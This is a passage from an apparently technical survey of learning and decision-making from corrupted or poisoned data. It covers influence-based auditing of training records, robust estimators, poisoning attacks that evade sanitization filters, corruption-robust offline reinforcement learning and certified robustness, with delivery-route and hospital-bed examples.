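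Ren and colleagues searched for the most damaging shifts of this sort in US census data. They treated each state as a separate decision problem, and the search could reweight both the people within a state and the states themselves, up to a limit. One task was to predict which people had low incomes and help a fixed number of them. On average, the shift that most reduced accuracy caused only 14 percent as much decision loss as the shift that was worst for the decision. A hospital that tested its system only against shifts that most reduce accuracy would badly underestimate the possible harm.

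The worst shift is hard to find because one person's effect on the decision depends on who else is present, so the method is approximate. In problems with eight people, it usually reached more than 80 percent of the loss found by a standard solver. The worst shift changed with the decision problem, for instance when helping some people cost more than helping others, so a hospital that changes its constraints would have to repeat the test.

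## Measuring which records a decision depends on

A hospital or delivery firm rarely knows which of its records are wrong, but it can find out whether a decision depends on a few of them and, if so, check those first.

### What to measure

Ranking alterations by prediction error is easy, but it can place a harmless alteration above a harmful one. Suppose a delivery firm plans 1,000 trips, and the faster route saves 10 minutes on each. One alteration makes every forecast for the faster route 3 minutes too high, which changes no choices. Another makes the forecast 12 minutes too high on only 20 trips. The second alteration's average error is 0.24 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for the first, but it makes the firm choose the slower route for those 20 trips and lose 10 minutes on each.

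The firm should measure the decisions directly. The *flip rate* is the share of actions that change when the records change. The firm can compute it without any true outcomes by running the system on both versions of the records. However, a flip between two nearly tied routes raises the rate as much as a flip that makes the trip an hour longer. The increase in regret reflects that difference, but the firm needs the true times for both routes to compute it.

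One way to measure how close a decision is to changing is to find the smallest alteration to the training data that would reverse it. For text classifiers, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, searched for the fewest training records whose removal flips a prediction. This number correlated with the classifier's predicted probability but also carried information that the probability did not. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, changed labels instead of removing records, and in their tests relabeling fewer than 2 percent of the training records was always enough. The two counts are not comparable, because removing a record only takes away its support for one answer, while relabeling it also adds support for the other.

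### What attacks and proofs establish

A successful attack gives a *lower bound* on the worst possible harm, because the worst case is at least as bad as what the attack did. A proof that no alteration within a budget can do more than a certain amount of harm gives an *upper bound*.

When we count the altered records needed to flip a choice, an attack gives an upper bound and a proof gives a lower bound, the reverse of what they give when we measure harm. For the driver, with alterations of up to 3 minutes, an attack flipped the choice by altering four records, and a proof showed that altering two was not enough. In a large model, the gap between the bounds may be much wider and hard to close.

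### Removing the most influential records

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed a check of this kind for studies in economics. They look for the largest change in a result that somebody could produce by removing at most a share α of the records. Trying every subset is hopeless. With 400 records and 4 removals there are more than a billion subsets, which would take 33 years at one second each. Their shortcut has three steps:

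1. Fit the model to all the records and use the influence function to estimate how much the result would change without each one.
2. Rank the records by this estimate, and add up the estimates from the top until the total is large enough to reverse the conclusion.
3. Remove those records and refit the model.

If the conclusion reverses after the refit, the analyst has proved that it depends on those records, however rough the estimates were. If the conclusion holds, another set of the same size might still reverse it.

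The table shows how many records Broderick and colleagues removed to reverse the sign of several published estimates.

| Estimated effect | All records | Records removed | After the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit on business profit, Mexico | −4.55 | 1 (under 0.01%) | 0.4 |
| Medicaid on days without impairment by poor health, Oregon | 1.317 | 73 (0.33%) | −0.023 |
| Medicaid on the chance of reporting good health, Oregon | 0.133 | 275 (1.18%) | −0.006 |
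| Cash transfers on neighbors' consumption, Mexico | 22.9 | 21 (0.55%) | −0.4 |
| Cash transfers on recipients' consumption, Mexico | 33.9 | 697 (6.63%) | −2.6 |

The microcredit estimate was not statistically significant to begin with, so a change of sign is not very surprising. But removing 15 of about 16,500 households produced a statistically significant gain of 7.03. The Oregon estimates were all significant, most of them strongly, but removing 10 people made one of them insignificant. Removing three records made the effect of cash transfers on recipients' neighbors insignificant, while the effect on the recipients themselves was much more robust. The original researchers had already excluded the neighbors with the highest consumption, so trimming outliers did not solve the problem.

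Collecting more data may not solve it either. Broderick and colleagues show that their method predicts a reversal when

Δ/σ ≤ T

Here Δ is how far the estimate has to move, σ is the noise in the data, and T depends on the share of records removed and on how the influences are distributed. For a simple average, σ is the standard deviation of the records. If 1 percent of the records are removed, T is about 0.027 for a normal distribution and at most 0.1 for any distribution. The number of records does not appear in the condition.

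Suppose route A is 0.2 minutes faster than route B on average, and the difference on a single pair of trips has a standard deviation of 8 minutes. The average difference is only 0.025 standard deviations, so removing the 1 percent of pairs most favorable to A makes B look faster. The average lies 2.5 standard errors from zero with 10,000 pairs and 25 with a million, but removing 1 percent reverses the ranking in both cases. Choosing the slower route would add only 0.2 minutes per trip on average, so a ranking that is easy to reverse may not matter much.

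Rankings of AI models can also depend on very few records. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing 0.003 percent of these preferences could change which model came first. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert judges and carefully constructed prompts, were notably more robust.

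Removing records is a good test for added false records. If removing any k records leaves the decision unchanged, no k added records can be responsible for it. The test is less informative about altered records, because altering a record can do more harm than removing it. For example, changing the driver's 19-minute record to 30 flipped the choice, but removing it raises route A's average by only 0.1 minutes, which is too little to do so.

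### Groups that matter only together

The refit exposes false alarms, but it cannot reveal an influential set of records that the ranking missed. The ranking assumes that a set's effect is the sum of its records' individual effects, which *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) identifies as a major weakness. According to *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025), this assumption makes estimates of a set's effect systematically too low.

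Removing records one at a time can miss a decision's dependence on several records together. Suppose the firm fits a line through zero to predict how much slower A is than B at a given traffic reading. In ten records the reading is 1 and A was a minute faster. In two more the reading is 10 and A was 10 minutes slower. The fitted slope is 0.90, so the firm chooses B whenever there is traffic. Removing either of the two unusual records lowers the slope only to 0.82, because the remaining one still outweighs the other ten. Removing both lowers it to −1, and the firm chooses A.

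For a line like this, the exact drop in the slope from removing a set S is

Σ xᵢrᵢ over the records in S, divided by Σ xᵢ² over the records that remain

where xᵢ is the reading and rᵢ the residual. Each unusual record contributes 9.5 to the numerator. Removing one leaves a denominator of 110, and removing both leaves only 10. The influence function keeps the original denominator of 210, so it predicts a total drop of 0.09 instead of 1.90.

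*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) reports ordinary linear regressions in which ranking records by estimated influence failed to find the few whose removal reverses the slope. In one test, adding a single extreme record to 1,000 others changed the slope from about −1 to almost 1. The fitted line passed so close to that record that its residual, and therefore its estimated influence, was nearly zero. The ranking picked a different record, and refitting without it did not reverse the slope. In a real dataset of 65,539 gene measurements, removing 172 records reversed the sign of the slope, but the influence ranking did not identify a set of up to 656 records that would do so. Adding up the exact effects of single removals also failed on this dataset.

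A *greedy* search does better by removing the most influential record and refitting before it chooses the next. It passed every test that Huang, Burt and colleagues ran. With 75,000 records and 50 features, it took about 76 seconds, which is quick enough for most purposes, though the influence ranking took only 0.03 seconds. The researchers also recommend plotting the data, since the records that caused the failures were easy to see.

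Greedy search can fail as well, because it never restores a record it has removed. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an example with five records in which the most influential single record is not in the most influential set of three. The paper also reports this problem in a microcredit trial in Mongolia, where the greedy search stayed on a worse path as it removed more records.

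One method finds the most influential set of k records exactly, for a regression with one coefficient of interest. It starts with a guess η for the largest possible change in the coefficient and gives each record the score xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ². The second term accounts for how removing the record shrinks the denominator. The method selects the k records with the highest scores, calculates the change from removing them, and uses that change as the new η. It repeats these steps until the set stays the same, which usually took about three rounds. It found the 100,000 most influential records out of a million in less than 0.2 seconds.

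An exact answer provides both an attack and a proof that no other set of records of that size can change the result more. However, the method does not refit any adjustment for other variables after records are removed. For full regressions, Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, reported that with three or more dimensions it was still hard to rule out a small set of records whose removal would reverse the result. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, have since produced such proofs for economic datasets with hundreds of dimensions.

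### From influential records to a better fit

These methods measure the effect of records on an estimate. Zhang and colleagues' reduced cost influence function measures their effect on the decision, and their algorithm uses it to give harmful records less weight. It needs a large training set that may contain errors and a small set of clean records. The version that did best in most of their tests works as follows:

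1. Fit the predictor to the training records. For each clean record v, predict the costs, find the computed best corner, and use the true costs to check whether that corner is really best.
2. Find the most fragile direction at v, which is the edge that sets the decision margin. If the decision is wrong, consider only edges along which the true cost falls.
3. For each training record j, estimate how extra weight on it would change the reduced cost of that edge. With edge direction δ, this is the reduced cost influence function:

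   RCIF(v, j) = −δᵀ (∂g/∂θ) H⁻¹∇ℓⱼ

4. Average this over the clean records, with a plus sign where the decision is right and a minus sign where it is wrong. The result is the record's score Ψⱼ. A high score means that the record supports right decisions or undermines wrong ones.
5. Give each training record a weight proportional to exp(λΨⱼ), with λ = 0.05, and refit the predictor. Repeat the whole procedure five times, adding up the scores.

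In the driver's altered file, one 30-minute record raises route A's average to 21.1 minutes, so the system picks B, at 21 minutes. A clean record shows that A takes 20 minutes and B takes 21, so the decision is wrong. The only edge leads from B to A. Extra weight on the 30-minute record would raise A's forecast at a rate of 30 − 21.1 = 8.9, making B look even better. The record's score is therefore −8.9, and its relative weight falls to 0.64. If the other nine records are close to 20.1 minutes, their scores are about 1 and their weights rise to 1.05. The refitted forecast for A is then about 20.7 minutes, and the system picks A again.

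An accurate record of an unusually slow trip would lose weight in the same way, because the score measures whether a record improves decisions on the clean set, not whether it is accurate. If the clean set is small or unrepresentative, the method can discard good evidence.

### How much reweighting recovers

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on finding the shortest path across a small grid, with 400 training records and 100 clean ones. They added random noise to the costs in 20 percent of the training records. This raised average regret from 0.851 to 1.003. Reweighting lowered it to 0.944, reversing 39 percent of the increase. The next best method reversed about 30 percent. It also uses influence functions, but applies them to the SPO+ loss instead of the reduced costs.

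How well reweighting works depends on the size of the clean set. The table shows regret in a similar test with 500 training records, again with 20 percent of them corrupted. Both the reweighted and unweighted fits include the clean records.

| Clean records | Reweighted | Unweighted | Clean records alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.060 | 0.986 | 1.185 |
| 20 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 1.247 |
| 50 | 0.935 | 0.963 | 1.037 |
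| 100 | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.956 |
| 200 | 0.869 | 0.918 | 0.887 |

With five clean records, reweighting hurt performance. With 20 or 50, the SPO+ version did slightly better than the version based on reduced costs. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted 30 percent of the training records instead, fitting only the clean records worked best once there were 150 of them.

The paper also has a theorem about when reweighting gives a smaller regret bound than the unweighted fit, but its condition cannot be met. The corruption would have to lower a record's score by more than 24 times the maximum absolute score, and a score can fall by at most twice that maximum.

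The 39 percent is also less impressive when compared with *trimmed regression*, which discards the records with the largest residuals, much as TRIM does. In a separate shortest-path test with the same share of random noise, trimmed regression recovered 79 percent of the loss and reweighting recovered 38 percent, although Zhang and colleagues gave the trimming method the true share of corrupted records. When they instead shifted 40 percent of the records moderately toward a wrong decision, trimming increased regret compared with no defense, while reweighting reduced it slightly. Reweighting is therefore most useful against errors that affect decisions without producing large residuals.

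Even then, the methods may not help if the errors are small. In another test, Zhang and colleagues changed each corrupted record just enough to flip its best action, and no method clearly improved on the unweighted fit. They attribute this to the weak signal that small changes leave in the influence function. But the corruption had done no damage for the methods to repair, since regret was 1.241 for the unweighted fit and 1.242 for the fit to entirely clean data.

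With a small neural network as the predictor, five rounds of reweighting raised the regret from 1.432 to 1.451. Zhang and colleagues suspect that errors in the influence estimates built up from round to round. A simpler version with a single round lowered the regret to 1.396.

### Auditing a decision system

A hospital that wants to audit its own system can start with the decision margins, which take little computation and show which decisions a small change in the forecast could flip. However, a decision with a wide margin can still be wrong if somebody has already altered the records heavily.

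For decisions with narrow margins or where a mistake would be serious, the hospital can then rank the training records by their influence on the most fragile margin, so that staff know which to check first. Koh and Liang flipped 10 percent of the labels in a dataset and simulated an inspector who corrected the wrong ones. The inspector repaired the data with fewer checks by starting with the most influential records than by starting with those with the largest losses or picking records at random. The ranking can miss an extreme record that has pulled the model toward itself, so plotting the data also helps.

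Next, the hospital should remove the top records, refit the model and see which decisions change. Removing the records one at a time, and refitting after each removal, finds many groups that a single ranking misses. The hospital should also remove whole groups that might share a fault, such as all the records from one ward, one sensor or one software version. If a faulty counter produced 50 records, deleting any one of them may change nothing, and this one-at-a-time search may never find the other 49.

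Konrad and Kuschnig warn that an influential set may reflect contamination, a distinct subgroup or a genuine finding. A hospital's busiest days are influential because they are rare and informative, and deleting them could leave the hospital short of beds the next winter. Staff should check such records against the original admission logs before changing or deleting them.

Removing records cannot show what would happen if somebody altered them or fed the system false readings. To test this, the hospital needs to alter training records and current inputs within realistic limits, first separately and then together, using both random and targeted changes. These stress tests can still miss the worst alteration. Without true outcomes, they show how many bed orders change but not how many of those changes would leave patients waiting.

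## Learning from data of which a share is corrupted

A hospital or delivery firm that audits its records will rarely find every wrong one, but it can choose a learning method that limits the harm done when a share ε of the records is corrupted.

### Medians and trimmed means

Suppose the delivery firm's ten recorded times for route A are 17, 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 21, 21, 22 and 23 minutes. As before, changing one 19 to 30 raises their average from 20 to 21.1, and the firm switches to route B, at 21 minutes. The *median*, halfway between the two middle times, rises only from 20 to 20.5. A *trimmed mean* that drops the highest and lowest times before averaging also gives 20.5. With either, the firm stays on A, even if the false entry is 1,000 minutes.

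This protection has limits. If somebody raises both the 17 and the 18 to 30, the trimmed mean drops only one of the false entries and rises to 22. The median rises to 21, which ties with B, and a third such change raises it to 21.5.

Robust estimates also lose some precision. If travel times follow a bell curve, the median of a large file needs about 57 percent more records to be as precise as the average. A mean calculated after dropping the highest and lowest tenths of the records needs only about 6 percent more.

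When data are skewed, the median can also misestimate the average, and more records do not fix the error. If route A takes 18 minutes on nine trips in ten and 40 minutes on the other, its average is 20.2 minutes and its median is 18. A firm that compares medians will choose A over a route that always takes 19 minutes, and lose an average of 1.2 minutes per trip.

Genuine delays can look exactly like tampering, which limits how accurate any method can be. Suppose a share ε of the recorded trips took σ/√ε longer than the rest, where σ is the usual standard deviation. These trips raise the average by σ√ε. The file looks the same whether they are real or somebody inserted them, so any estimate of the true average is wrong by at least σ√ε/2 in one of the two cases, however many records there are. With ε at 1 percent, that is 0.05 standard deviations. Stronger assumptions about the data, such as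 that it follows a bell curve, can lower this limit.

### Filters and coordinated poison

A common defense is to delete suspicious records before fitting the model. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tests attacks on five such filters for linear classifiers. Two remove records far from the center of their class. The other three remove, respectively, records far from their nearest neighbors, records that a first model fits badly, and records outside the data's main directions of variation. By adding 3 percent poisoned records, the attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3 to 24 percent and a movie review classifier's from 12 to 29 percent. The older attacks tested, which took no account of filters, failed.

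The new attacks place the poisoned records close together, so that each has near neighbors. One attack also begins by choosing a bad model that would still fit the training data well, then searches for poisoned records that lead the learner to that model. The finished model fits those records well, so a filter that flags records with large errors misses them.

The same thing can happen in the driver's file. If someone adds 3 minutes to each of the four shortest times, every time lies between 20 and 23 minutes. No record stands out and the file looks tidier, but the average has risen to 21.2 and the trimmed mean to 21.1.

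Koh and colleagues gave their attacker the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure, which few real attackers would have. A person might also notice records that an automatic filter accepts. Still, the results show that a filter's success against random errors or simple attacks is weak evidence of security.

Newer methods examine the records jointly. If a share ε of the records moves the average by m in some direction, those records lie about m/ε away on average and add about m²/ε to the variance in that direction. The methods look for directions with too much variance, reduce the influence of the records responsible, and repeat. Any bad records that remain can move the average by only about σ√ε, the same order as the limit above. This error does not grow with the number of features, whereas the small errors from taking a separate median for each feature add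 up. This would still not protect the driver, because with four altered records in ten, σ√ε is about 1.1 minutes and the gap between the routes is 1 minute.

### Preparing for drift with a contaminated file

Distributionally robust learning, the protection against drift described earlier, solves the following problem for a model with parameters w:

minimize over w: max over Q within ρ of P of E_Q[ℓ(w; x, y)]

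Here P is the central distribution, ρ is the largest drift considered, and ℓ is the loss. In practice, P is usually the distribution of the recorded data. If those data are contaminated, the method covers drift from the wrong distribution.

Some versions make the problem worse by giving extreme records more weight. If the delivery firm judges each route by the slowest tenth of its trips, the false 30-minute entry raises A's figure by 7 minutes, from 23 to 30, whereas it raises the average by only 1.1 minutes. Increasing ρ until it covers the contamination doesn't solve the problem either. Under Wasserstein distance, which measures how far records have to move on average, changing one of ten times from 19 to 1,000 minutes moves the file by 98.1 minutes, and a firm that prepared for drift of that size would be far too cautious.

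Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, treat the two problems separately. They first turn the drift into a penalty. Assume that the loss depends on the features only through the score w·x, and changes by at most K per unit of the score. Moving a record's features a distance r then changes its loss by at most Kr‖w‖. If only the features drift, by ρ on average, the average loss rises by at most ρK‖w‖, and an opponent can get as close to this as he likes by moving a few records very far. The problem becomes

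minimize over w: (1/N) Σ ℓ(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) + ρK‖w‖

The penalty doesn't depend on the records, so contamination affects only the average loss. The gradient of the average loss is (1/N) Σ βᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ holds the features of record i and βᵢ is the slope of the loss at that record. No slope exceeds K, but a false record with extreme features could still dominate the sum. The method therefore replaces the sum with a robust estimate and alternates between updating the slopes and updating w.

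The method's guarantee covers an adversary who reads the clean file and replaces a share ε of it. The resulting loss is within a constant times ‖w⋆‖σK√ε of the best possible, where w⋆ is the best parameter vector and σ bounds the standard deviation of the features in every direction. Quadrupling ε doubles this bound. The method needs on the order of d/ε records for d features, up to logarithmic factors, and more records do not remove the error.

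Ordering hospital beds fits these assumptions if the order is a linear function of the features. With the earlier costs of 4 for a missing bed and 1 for an unused one, the loss is convex and K is 4. Squared error does not fit, because an opponent can increase it without limit by moving a tiny share of the records farther. Regret in choosing a route doesn't fit either, because it jumps when the choice changes, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover that problem.

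### Why sequences are harder

A learner that makes a sequence of decisions needs good estimates for every action it might take, and an adversary can target the weakest estimate. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues study an adversary who sees all the recorded transitions and replaces a share ε of them.

Suppose the data cover 20 combinations of state and action. The rarest one has at most a twentieth of the records. If ε is 1 percent and the adversary alters only records of that combination, he can change a fifth of them or more, and so move its average reward by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the altered data show an average reward 0.1 higher for this action than for another in the same state, the true average may be 0.1 higher or 0.1 lower. Whichever action the learner chooses, it loses 0.1 per step in one of the two cases, or 0.7 over seven steps.

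Zhang and colleagues use this argument to prove that a loss of order dHε is unavoidable in the worst case, where H is the number of steps and d is the number of features (in a plain table, the number of combinations). The limit holds even if the learner can choose how to collect the data, and even if the adversary alters only rewards without seeing the data. When d reaches 1/ε, no learner can guarantee a useful result.

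### Robust regression inside value iteration

Their method assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action. It works backward through the episode:

1. Split the records at random into H parts, one for each step.
2. For the last step, fit the recorded rewards to the features with a robust regression.
3. For each earlier step, fit the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the next state in the same way.
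4. If the data leave out some actions, subtract a penalty that is larger for actions with fewer records.
5. In every state, choose the action with the highest remaining value.

With full coverage, the method needs no penalty. Let ξ be the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance, which in a table is the share of records for the rarest combination. Up to a constant, the loss is at most a term that shrinks like 1/√N plus

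(σ + H)H²ε/ξ

where σ now measures the noise in the rewards. Since ξ is at most 1/d, the best case is about H³dε. This matches the unavoidable loss in d and ε but is larger by a factor of H². For 20 equally common combinations and seven steps, the bound is 6,860ε even without reward noise or the constant. The most anyone can earn in seven steps is 7, so the guarantee says something only when fewer than about 0.1 percent of the records are corrupt.

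If the data cover only one good policy, the loss from corruption is of order H²d√(κε). In the tabular case, κ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, between how often that policy uses a pair and how often the pair appears in the data. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a better method could replace √ε with ε, which would be ten times smaller at ε = 0.01.

The penalty in this case depends on ε. In the tabular setting, it is roughly H√(ε/ν) for a state-action combination with a share ν of the records. If 1 percent of the data are corrupt, an action with 1 percent of the records gets a penalty of about H, the most any policy can earn, so the learner rejects that action. The learner may trust a poisoned action if the user sets ε too low, and it rejects good but rare actions if ε is too high. No learner can avoid this tradeoff without full coverage, as the earlier example of two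 partner hospitals showed.

### Nonlinear values, many features and several agents

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption of linearity. It measures corruption by ζ, the sum of how far the alterations shift the expected reward plus next value at each step. Many small errors can therefore have the same ζ as a few large ones. The adversary changes rewards and next states during data collection.

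The method gives less weight to records of unusual states and actions, where a single false record has the most influence. These weights depend on one another, so the method recalculates them until they stop changing. With these weights, the loss from corruption is proportional to ζ/n, where ζ is the amount of corruption and n is the number of trajectories. If n is 10,000 and ζ is 100, ζ/n is 0.01, whereas a bound proportional to the square root of ζ/n gives 0.1.

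In the linear case, the loss is of order dζ/n, which matches the lower bound Ye and colleagues prove. This result assumes that the data cover every direction well. Under similarly full coverage, the earlier method's loss was already proportional to ε, so the main advance is allowing nonlinear models. The theory also requires the user to know ζ, but Ye and colleagues tuned the corresponding setting in their experiments.

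Tran and colleagues consider data with more features than trajectories, where only s of the d features matter. The usual approach penalizes each state and action for uncertainty. Because the learner does not know which features matter, the penalty adds up uncertainty over all of them and becomes so large that the guarantee is vacuous. Their method instead estimates the value of whole policies cautiously, which replaces d with s in the main error term.

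The most accurate version needs a regression that is too slow in general because it has to search through sets of features. Its prediction error grows with the square root of ε, the corrupted share of the data. A fast alternative's error grows with the fourth root of ε. Ignoring constant factors, 1 percent corruption gives an error of about 0.32 with the fast method and 0.1 with the slow one.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, study settings with several agents whose rewards the learner must infer from preferences. Each record contains two trajectories and a label for each agent showing which trajectory it prefers. The learner looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. The data must cover both the equilibrium and each agent's deviations from it, because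 the learner must estimate what that agent would gain by deviating.

With full coverage, the total that agents could gain by deviating is almost proportional to ε. When the data cover only the equilibrium and deviations from it by one agent at a time, this total grows like √ε. The methods that achieve these two rates take too much computation to be practical. Nika and colleagues keep the √ε rate with a much faster method by accepting a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which the agents follow a shared random plan and none gains by deciding in advance to ignore it.

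The table shows how the loss from corruption grows. The papers scale features and rewards differently, so the powers of ε are more comparable than the other factors.

| Method | Coverage | Loss from corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, linear | Full | H³ε/ξ |
| Zhang and colleagues, linear | One good policy | H²d√(κε) |
| Ye and colleagues, linear case | Full | dζ/n |
| Tran and colleagues, sparse | Full | H³s√ε/ξ |
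| Tran and colleagues, sparse | One good policy | H³√(sκε) |
| Nika and colleagues, several agents | Full | almost proportional to ε |
| Nika and colleagues, several agents | Equilibrium and single deviations | proportional to √ε |

### Using the attacker's thrift against him

All these methods assume that the adversary can corrupt only a limited amount of the data. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) instead assumes that he can change every reward but makes the smallest change that gets the learner to adopt his chosen policy. Such an attack leaves a trace, because it puts the chosen policy ahead of some alternatives by exactly the margin the adversary set.

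Suppose two actions have recorded rewards of 0.55 and 0.45, and the attacker is known to use a margin of 0.1. The true rewards could be 0.3 and 0.7, because the smallest attack that puts the first action ahead by 0.1 would raise its reward by 0.25 and lower the other by 0.25. Choosing each action half the time earns 0.5 on average with or without the attack, because the attack doesn't change the sum of the two rewards. If the attack did happen, a learner that treated the recorded rewards as true would choose the first action and earn only 0.3.

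In longer problems, the defender finds the policy with the best worst case by solving a linear program. That policy scores at least as high under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. In a small example with four states, the attacker's policy scored −0.42 under the true rewards, the defender's 0.03 and the best policy 0.34. The guarantee depends on the attacker making the smallest change to the rewards that achieves his goal. If he knew about the defense, he could change them slightly more and leave a gap of 0.15 in the two-action example. A defender looking for a margin of exactly 0.1 would then choose the first action. Banihashem and colleagues also give a version of the defense that needs only an upper limit on the margin.

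### Protecting the value estimates

Most practical algorithms have weaker guarantees or none, but they work with neural networks and at much higher corruption rates. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* adapts implicit Q-learning (IQL) to corrupted data by putting all state variables on a common scale, using a loss that limits the influence of outliers, and training several value networks instead of two.

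The second change matters most, and it mainly protects against false next states. These produce a few extremely wrong targets r + γV(s′), which dominate the fit under squared error. The *Huber loss* is quadratic for errors up to some δ and linear beyond it, so a record's influence on the fit stops growing once its error passes δ. With δ = 2 minutes, the driver's altered file gives an estimate of 20.5 for route A, the same as the median.

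The value networks' estimates tend to differ more on corrupted records. Ordinary IQL takes the lower of two estimates, which reduces the influence of these records. But when the recorded next states are false, repeatedly taking the minimum can drive the values far below zero. The robust version takes a low quantile of several estimates, which is less extreme than the minimum.

The table shows average scores on the D4RL scale for three simulated robots when 30 percent of the transitions have one altered field. Random changes add noise of up to one standard deviation. Deliberate changes reverse the sign of rewards, while a gradient search finds harmful changes to the other fields.

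| Altered field | IQL, random | Robust IQL, random | IQL, deliberate | Robust IQL, deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Action | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Reward | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next state | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |
| Average | 43.6 | 60.0 | 33.1 | 56.2 |

The robust version did better in every row, and its advantage was by far the largest when next states were false. It remained weakest against random noise in the states. That noise did more damage than the deliberate changes to states, so the gradient search missed stronger attacks.

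The paper also gives an error bound for ordinary IQL. The bound grows with the square root of the average corruption per record, so it shrinks to zero only if that average does. If a fixed 30 percent of the records were bad, more data would not bring the bound to zero.

Ye and colleagues also built a practical version of their method. It trains ten value networks and gives less weight to records on which the networks disagree, which protects against false rewards and next states. Across three robots and four kinds of corruption, the method's average return was 2,213, compared with 1,084 for the same learner without the weights. Much of that gain comes from one robot whose returns are on a larger scale. On the other two, the average return rose by 53 percent.

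### Correcting the records

An algorithm can also do without value estimates. The *Decision Transformer* treats a trajectory as a sequence and predicts the next action from earlier states and actions and from the total reward still to come. It uses no Bellman backups, so a false next state cannot spread errors through them. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that the Decision Transformer resisted corruption better than most value-based methods, especially when trained on only a tenth of the trajectories.

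The *Robust Decision Transformer* adds three protections. During training, it randomly blanks out parts of its internal representation of each input, so that it relies less on any single input, including a false state. It also gives each recorded action and reward a weight of exp(−βe²), where e is the prediction error. With β = 1, an error of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.78 and an error of 2 gives 0.02. Finally, it replaces actions and rewards that have unusually large errors with its own predictions. It doesn't correct states, because they have too many dimensions to predict reliably.

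With 30 percent of the data corrupted, the robust version scored 29 percent higher overall than the plain Decision Transformer. Xu and colleagues tested both random and deliberate changes. Like the filters above, the method assumes that false records fit the model badly. But coordinated false records may fit well, and a correct but rare action may fit badly, in which case the method would permanently overwrite the correct action.

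Deleting corrupted records can be harmful even if the filter makes no mistakes. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, removed exactly the corrupted records and trained several learners on the rest. Performance did not fully recover, particularly with small datasets, and sequence models failed on trajectories broken by the deletions. ADG therefore tries to repair the records, either the states alone or the states, actions and rewards together.

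ADG relies on the ability of diffusion models to remove noise. An ordinary diffusion model trained on a partly corrupted file would learn the corruption too. ADG therefore first adds so much noise to every record that clean and corrupted records become hard to tell apart. For example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 50 minutes to recorded times of 19 and 30 minutes produces two results with almost the same distribution. A model trained on these noisy records learns the general pattern of the data. ADG uses this model to flag records that seem to contain extra noise, trains a second model on the rest, and uses the second model to repair the flagged records based on the steps before and after them.

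ADG requires no clean data, and any offline learner can use the repaired dataset. In tests on three robots, ADG did about as well as deleting exactly the corrupted records for value-based learners, and much better for sequence models. Liu and colleagues also report improvements under deliberate corruption, but their theory assumes Gaussian noise. A false record that an attacker made to fit its neighbors would be harder to detect. Adding too much noise in the first stage also erases the detail that the detector needs.

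### Random actions and deliberate ones

*Drift Q-Learning* (Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues, 2026) presents DriftQL, a method that copes with bad actions without identifying them. It trains a policy that proposes several actions for each state. Training pulls the proposals toward the recorded action, pushes them away from one another, and favors those with high estimated value. The researchers tested DriftQL on data in which 20, 30 or 40 percent of the actions were random. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, it had the highest success rate at every level. In a maze, an older method called ReBRAC did better at 20 and 30 percent, and DriftQL did best at 40 percent.

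This experiment tests robustness to poor behavior more than to false records. Houssaini and colleagues put the random actions into the rule that collects the data, so the robot apparently carried them out. If so, the recorded rewards and next states are accurate and show that the random actions worked badly.

Random actions, like other random errors, partly cancel out. Suppose the right action is 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. If 40 percent of the recorded actions are random, the average recorded action is 0.48, but if an adversary replaces those actions with −1, the average is 0.08. An adversary can also attach high rewards to the false actions, as the backdoor attacks did, so that the learner overestimates their value.

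In the robust IQL tests, deliberate changes to actions did far more damage than random ones at the same corruption rate. DriftQL's results are therefore encouraging for a hospital whose staff sometimes made haphazard decisions, but they do not show how the method would perform on falsified data.

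## Guarantees that an action survives a number of altered records

Many of the methods in the previous section did well in tests, but a stronger attack might still defeat them. A *certificate* is a proof that no alteration up to a stated size can change the chosen action, or push the reward below a certain level.

### What a certificate covers

Suppose a hospital's system recommends opening a ward, and a certificate shows that no change to five or fewer training records could alter this recommendation. The hospital can use the certificate without knowing whether anyone has tampered with its records. If someone has already altered five, the original records differ from the present ones only in those five, so the system would have made the same recommendation if trained on the originals.

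A certified recommendation may still be wrong. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) distinguishes a proof that a prediction stays the same from a stronger proof that it stays correct, which is possible only if the prediction was already right. A system that opened the ward every day regardless of the records would satisfy the weaker proof however many records were altered. Certificates for training data also hold only if the system reads accurate data when it decides, so they don't protect against a false occupancy count on the day of the decision.

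### Fifty policies and a vote

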